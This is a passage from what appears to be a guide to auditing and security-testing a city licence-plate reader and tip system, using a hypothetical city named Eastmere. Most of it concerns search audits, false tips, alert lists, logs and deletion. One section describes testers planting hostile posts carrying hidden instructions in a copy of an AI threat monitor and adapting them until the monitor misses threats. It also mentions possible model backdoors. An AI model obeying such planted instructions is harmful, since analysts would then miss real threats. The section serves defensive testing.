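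Another 84 searches in the sample have reasons too vague to check. The assessors report them separately, because counting them as proper would reward officers for writing less. An audit can reach a favourable conclusion about a programme's reporting even when many individual searches remain unexplained. In Austin, Texas, one in five searches had no clearly documented reason at several points during a pilot, according to the Austin Chronicle. Yet the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) found that the police unit overseeing the programme had generally reported accurate figures and ensured compliance with policy.

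A real audit in Atlanta shows how much depends on how reviewers select searches. City leaders said that 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07 per cent, needed further review (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). A random sample would need nearly 4,400 searches for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 79. In September the police chief expected the investigation of those searches to take up to 60 days. Two months later, 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that the other 99.93 per cent had followed policy and that the investigation would finish within the next 60 days.

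The 79 may all turn out to be proper. But the 99.93 per cent figure also depends on the audit having flagged every improper search, and the published accounts do not explain how the reviewers chose what to flag. The same doubt applies to smaller audits that start from flagged searches. WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026) reports that Flock flagged 32 searches in McDonough, Georgia, and that the department found no violations. Public Media Network's *KDPS Reports on October License Plate Reader Audit to Citizens Review Board* (2026) reports that police in Kalamazoo, Michigan, reviewed all the searches flagged in October and found them proper.

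Flags are still the better way to catch a particular offender. Suppose one Eastmere officer ran seven improper searches, as Cristian Morales did in Menasha. A random sample of 300 searches from 120,000 would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. For 28 searches, the number in the Little Rock case, the chance is about 7 per cent. Flagging repeated plates or off-duty searches is much more likely to catch them. In Georgia, allegations of misuse increased after Flock released its audit tool (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). Eastmere uses flags to find offenders and the random sample to estimate how much misuse the flags miss.

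### Planted tips and hostile posts

The testers send 100 false tips through the web form over several weeks. A tip "gets through" if an officer receives it as a lead before anyone has found evidence for it from a source other than the sender.

Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If the true pass rate were 3 per cent, all 100 tips would still fail about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 4.8 per cent. When none of *n* planted tips gets through, the highest pass rate that fits the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence is:

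> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

- For 100 tips, the limit is 3.0 per cent.
- For 300 tips, it is 1.0 per cent.

If Eastmere received 1,500 malicious tips a year and 3 per cent passed, officers would go after about 45 people based only on a tip from one hostile sender.

The formula treats each planted tip as an independent trial that resembles what a real attacker would send. A hundred versions of one story would be closer to one trial than to a hundred, so several people write the tips, including a former tip analyst and someone who advises victims of domestic abuse. The analysts know that a test will happen during the year but not when.

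In Eastmere, four of the 100 tips got through, so the best estimate of the rate is 4 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 8.9 per cent. The testers sent 50 tips on normal days and 50 during a simulated flood, and all four that got through arrived during the flood. This suggests that tired analysts stop checking, but the evidence is weak, because all four would fall in the flood half about 6 per cent of the time even if the flood made no difference. The flood also knocked the form offline for two hours.

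The testers put hostile posts into a copy of the monitor, so nothing false appears on a real platform. They start with a fixed set of posts, some with planted instructions and some without, and check whether analysts still see the threats. They then try to defeat the monitor by any permitted method, changing their posts after each failure, as Nasr and colleagues did.

The formula for planted tips does not apply to this second stage because the testers learn from each attempt. The useful measure is how long they take to succeed. If a skilled tester can hide a threat within two hours, a motivated stranger can probably do it too. Eastmere's testers have not succeeded after ten days, which is encouraging, but a better attacker still might.

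Suppliers can change a model without changing anything the analyst sees. Eastmere's contract therefore requires notice before each update. Before switching, the city runs a secret set of 500 posts and tips twice through the old version, to see how much its answers vary between identical runs, and then through the new version. The assessors compare the threats each version misses and the share of its flags that are wrong. They also follow OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, which recommends recording the model's version with its inputs and outputs so that staff can reconstruct an incident later.

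### Alerts, logs, deletion and recovery

The assessors trace 300 randomly chosen alert-list entries to their original cases and find that six, or 2 per cent, should no longer be there. At that rate, a list of 40,000 would have about 800 outdated entries. They then ask the state to add and delete an entry for a city-owned car. The central copy updates in four minutes, but a patrol car that has been switched off overnight still gives an alert 26 hours later. A driver who has just got a stolen car back could face armed officers during that time.

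Officers then respond to 20 staged alerts on a training ground. Some photographs do not match the plate in the alert, and some entries are out of date. The officers catch all the mismatches but call to check whether an entry is current only when the instructor reminds them. The assessors recommend that the dispatcher make that call automatically, because an officer near a possibly dangerous driver has little time to remember it.

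To check the audit log, the testers ask the most senior administrator to alter one marked entry. The administrator manages to change the police department's copy, but the city auditor holds a second copy that the police cannot change, and a nightly comparison of the two reveals the edit. The log passes only because of that second copy.

A deletion test must run longer than the storage limit. The assessors create 50 marked sightings and search for them on day 31 in the live database, the backups and the supplier's test files. Minneapolis police were already checking deletion, but the city's auditors found that they had not fully developed or formally approved a procedure for carrying out and documenting the checks. A department that doesn't document its checks may be unable to prove it made them.

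The last exercise assumes that an intruder has already changed the data. A tester alters 1,000 sightings and 20 alert-list entries in an isolated copy over 14 days, and tells the staff only that something is wrong. The staff must find when the changes began, restore the correct records, and keep the genuine sightings recorded since then.

Eastmere keeps nightly backups for seven days, so every available backup contains some of the false records. Keeping backups longer would solve this problem but would also preserve drivers' movements past the deletion date. The assessors suggest keeping older copies of the alert list, which is small, and storing a hash of each hour's sightings separately. The hashes would show which hours' records someone had altered without creating a second archive of where people drove, but they could not restore the original sightings.

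Staff take six hours to identify the false records by comparing them with the cameras' upload logs. In a real incident, partner agencies might have downloaded some of the false records by then. Eastmere has no way to recall them and no list of whom to contact.

### Ranking by harm to recorded people

Security reports often rank flaws by their effect on the system's owner. Eastmere scores harm to the people recorded separately and gives it the same weight as harm to the owner. A public defender and an adviser on domestic abuse help with those scores, because police staff may not know what harm a leaked address can cause.

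Likelihood is 1 for events that need rare skill or luck, 2 for events that are plausible within a year, and 3 for events that are already happening or easy for an ordinary person to cause. Harm is 1 for a nuisance, 2 for some lost privacy or a brief loss of service, 3 for a wrongful arrest or a collapsed case, and 4 for danger to life or loss of control over the whole database. The combined score is the likelihood multiplied by the larger of the two harm scores. If two findings have the same combined score, the one with more harm to people comes first.

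| Finding | Likelihood | Harm to people | Harm to operator | Score from operator's harm only | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol cars keep cleared vehicles on the list for 26 hours | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| About 1% of searches are improper | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Nine agencies have access without approval | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Four of 100 false tips become leads | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
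| A flood takes the tip form offline | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Supplier's shared account has no second login check | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Older cameras hold readable clips | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| City cannot recall false records from partners | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The crashed tip form ranks first and the false tips tie for last when only harm to the operator counts. Including harm to people moves the false tips above the crash. Averaging the two harm scores would have partly hidden this change, because the police lose little when they visit the wrong house.

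The scores are crude. Multiplication ranks the supplier's account below a two-hour outage, although someone who stole that account could copy the whole database. The results that stop deployment therefore do so regardless of the score.

### Decision, repair and retest

Five findings meet a condition for stopping: the patrol-car lists, the nine agencies, the false tips, the shared account and the older cameras. The council therefore postpones its decision on whether to make the system permanent and suspends the affected parts of the pilot.

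The police chief objects that the delay will let criminals escape. Atlanta's chief said that plate searches were connected to 62.2 per cent of the city's homicides and 32.1 per cent of its motor vehicle-related arrests in 2026, 95.5 WSB reported. These figures show that detectives use the tool often, but not how many cases they would have failed to solve without it. Eastmere preserves much of the benefit by keeping its 250 newer cameras running for searches while it repairs the rest of the system.

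Some repairs take minutes, and staff remove the nine agencies, the 14 old accounts and the supplier's shared login on the first day. Patrol cars must now download a fresh alert list before showing an alert, and the software blocks any search without a case number. A tip can become a lead only after an analyst records independent evidence. The supplier cannot fix the older cameras without new hardware, so the city switches off all 150.

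The same testers then repeat every failed test and a selection of those that passed, because a repair can break something else. For example, a patrol car that can no longer use an old list may show no alerts where the mobile signal is poor. The testers also write 300 new false tips, because the analysts have learned to recognise the old ones, and send half of them during a flood. None of the 300 gets through, so the pass rate is probably below 1 per cent under these conditions.

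Retesting the search rule takes longer because officers who know that someone is reading their searches will behave better for a while. The assessors therefore wait three months before they draw a new sample. The council can approve the system in the meantime, on condition that it sees the retest results.

### How often to test again

A yearly penetration test is too slow to catch newly published software flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If a flaw is published on a random day, a yearly test has a 22 per cent chance of taking place within the next 80 days, and a quarterly test has a chance of about 88 per cent.

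Even continuous testing would come too late for some flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers first exploited in those six months. Attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published in 23 per cent of cases, and within the following 31 days in another 15 per cent. Before a flaw is public, the city can reduce the risk only by exposing fewer devices to the internet, limiting each account more tightly and monitoring the system well.

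People are finding many more flaws with AI, but the evidence on attacks is mixed. The number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent from the previous half-year, while the number newly exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that the danger had been exaggerated so far.

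Other counts point to faster attacks. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Google's figures show exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent (Woollacott, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, 2026). The companies probably count different sets of flaws, so a city should not plan around any one of these numbers.

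VulnCheck's data also stop in June, and later evidence is more worrying. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, although none used a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Then two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, warns that this progress changes the risk for every organisation. The agency advises them to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

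CISA (2026) announced a directive on 10 June that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, lists the four factors used to judge risk as public exposure, known exploitation, whether an attack can be automated, and technical impact. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The directive does not bind cities, but CISA encourages others to follow it, according to Inside Privacy. FedRAMP makes matching rules mandatory for its suppliers from 7 December, so a city that uses one of them can reasonably ask for the same deadline.

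Some flaws have no patch to install. VulnCheck (2026) tracked 1,611 AI-discovered flaws and found only 27 released patches by 21 July. Eastmere's contract therefore also specifies who can disconnect a vulnerable device while the supplier works on a fix.

The city adopts this schedule:

| Test | Interval | Extra test after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan for known flaws in anything that faces the internet | Daily | A warning of active attacks |
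| Comparison of accounts and partner agencies with approved lists | Daily | Any change of settings by the supplier |
| Random sample of 300 searches | Monthly | A complaint or arrest |
| Planted tips and posts | Every three months | A new model version or set of instructions |
| Alert-list entries and deletion times | Every three months | A wrongful stop |
| Recovery from corrupted data | Every six months | A change of database or backup |
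| Full penetration test, including stolen cameras | Yearly | A new camera model or major redesign |

The monthly samples add up to 3,600 searches a year. Even if the rate of improper searches falls to 0.1 per cent, that gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one, again assuming that the reviewer would recognise it. Atlanta has also moved to monthly audits. Minnesota law requires an independent audit only every two years, and the Minneapolis audit of February 2026 covered a period that had ended 14 months earlier.

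### Who should assess

An assessor needs both independence from the police and direct access to the system, but audits in Minnesota show that an assessor can have one without the other. In Robbinsdale, Minnesota Security Consortium's *Robbinsdale Police Department 2026 AXON ALPR Audit Executive Summary* (2026) claims independence on the grounds that the consortium neither operates the system nor has access to it. In St. Paul, LOGIS's *St. Paul Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Biennial Audit* (2025) relied partly on a screen print of one sample plate record, which the police had supplied. One record can show that the system is able to store a record properly, but not that it always does.

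Minneapolis has a better arrangement. Its city auditor is independent of the police department and obtained direct access to the plate-reader software for the review. Read-only access does not make auditors less independent, because they have no part in running the system. Their independence is at risk when a police chief can choose them, limit their questions or decide whether to rehire them.

Eastmere's council therefore gives the job to the city auditor, who hires a technical firm and pays it from the council's budget. The firm must not sell surveillance products or have worked for the supplier in the past three years, and the city changes firms after three assessments. Police officers help interpret searches, since an outsider may not know why a detective would look up the same car 40 times. The officers do not make the final judgement.

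Outsiders can also provide a second check. In Elk Grove, California, a citizen-led audit alleged that out-of-state agencies might have accessed the city's data in violation of state law (CBS News, *Audit raises questions over who is accessing Elk Grove license plate camera*, 2026). Kalamazoo's police present their audits to a citizens' board. A state auditor can compare several departments at once, as the California State Auditor (2020) did when it found that four agencies had not consistently met privacy requirements. But volunteers and boards usually see only what the city gives them, so they can't replace an auditor who has access to the system.

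### What tests cannot show

A penetration test can reveal a way in, but it can't prove that nobody used it earlier. Eastmere's auditors find no sign that a thief used the supplier's shared account. This is weak evidence that none did, because a thief's searches would look like the support staff's own.

The planted tips do not test every kind of attack, such as one by a person who spends a year building a reputation as a reliable informant before sending an important false tip. The model could also contain a backdoor whose trigger the testers never thought to try, and a foreign state may know of a flaw that no scanner detects.

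Some harms leave no data to measure. For example, no log shows who stopped attending a clinic or a protest because of the cameras. Even if the system passed every test, the council would still have to decide whether the city should record everyone's movements to catch a small number of offenders.

### What to publish

Palo Alto, California, publishes two monthly reports that Flock generates automatically, according to Mountain View Voice (2026). One lists other agencies' searches of the city's network, and the other lists searches by the city's own officers. Residents therefore get regular information without filing a records request. Redwood City's police, by contrast, had not publicly disclosed the unauthorised searches there before a committee meeting in August 2026.

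Eastmere publishes the scope, the number of items in each test, the failures, the unclear cases and everything the assessors did not test. It also publishes the conditions for stopping and explains any decision to continue after one has been met. Reporting that "none of 300 false tips got through, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent" shows residents how much the test could detect, whereas "no false tips got through" sounds like a guarantee.

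The city withholds plate numbers and the details of flaws that attackers could still use. It sets a date to publish each withheld flaw, normally the day after the repair, and needs the auditor's written consent to set a date more than 90 days away. Without this limit, the police could keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

A carelessly redacted file can leak the information it was meant to hide. The police department in Alameda, California, published an audit with black bars over officers' names and parts of their searches, but readers could select and copy the text underneath. The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026) reports that city staff corrected the file. Eastmere deletes sensitive text instead of covering it, and someone outside the police department tries to recover the deleted text before the file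 goes online.
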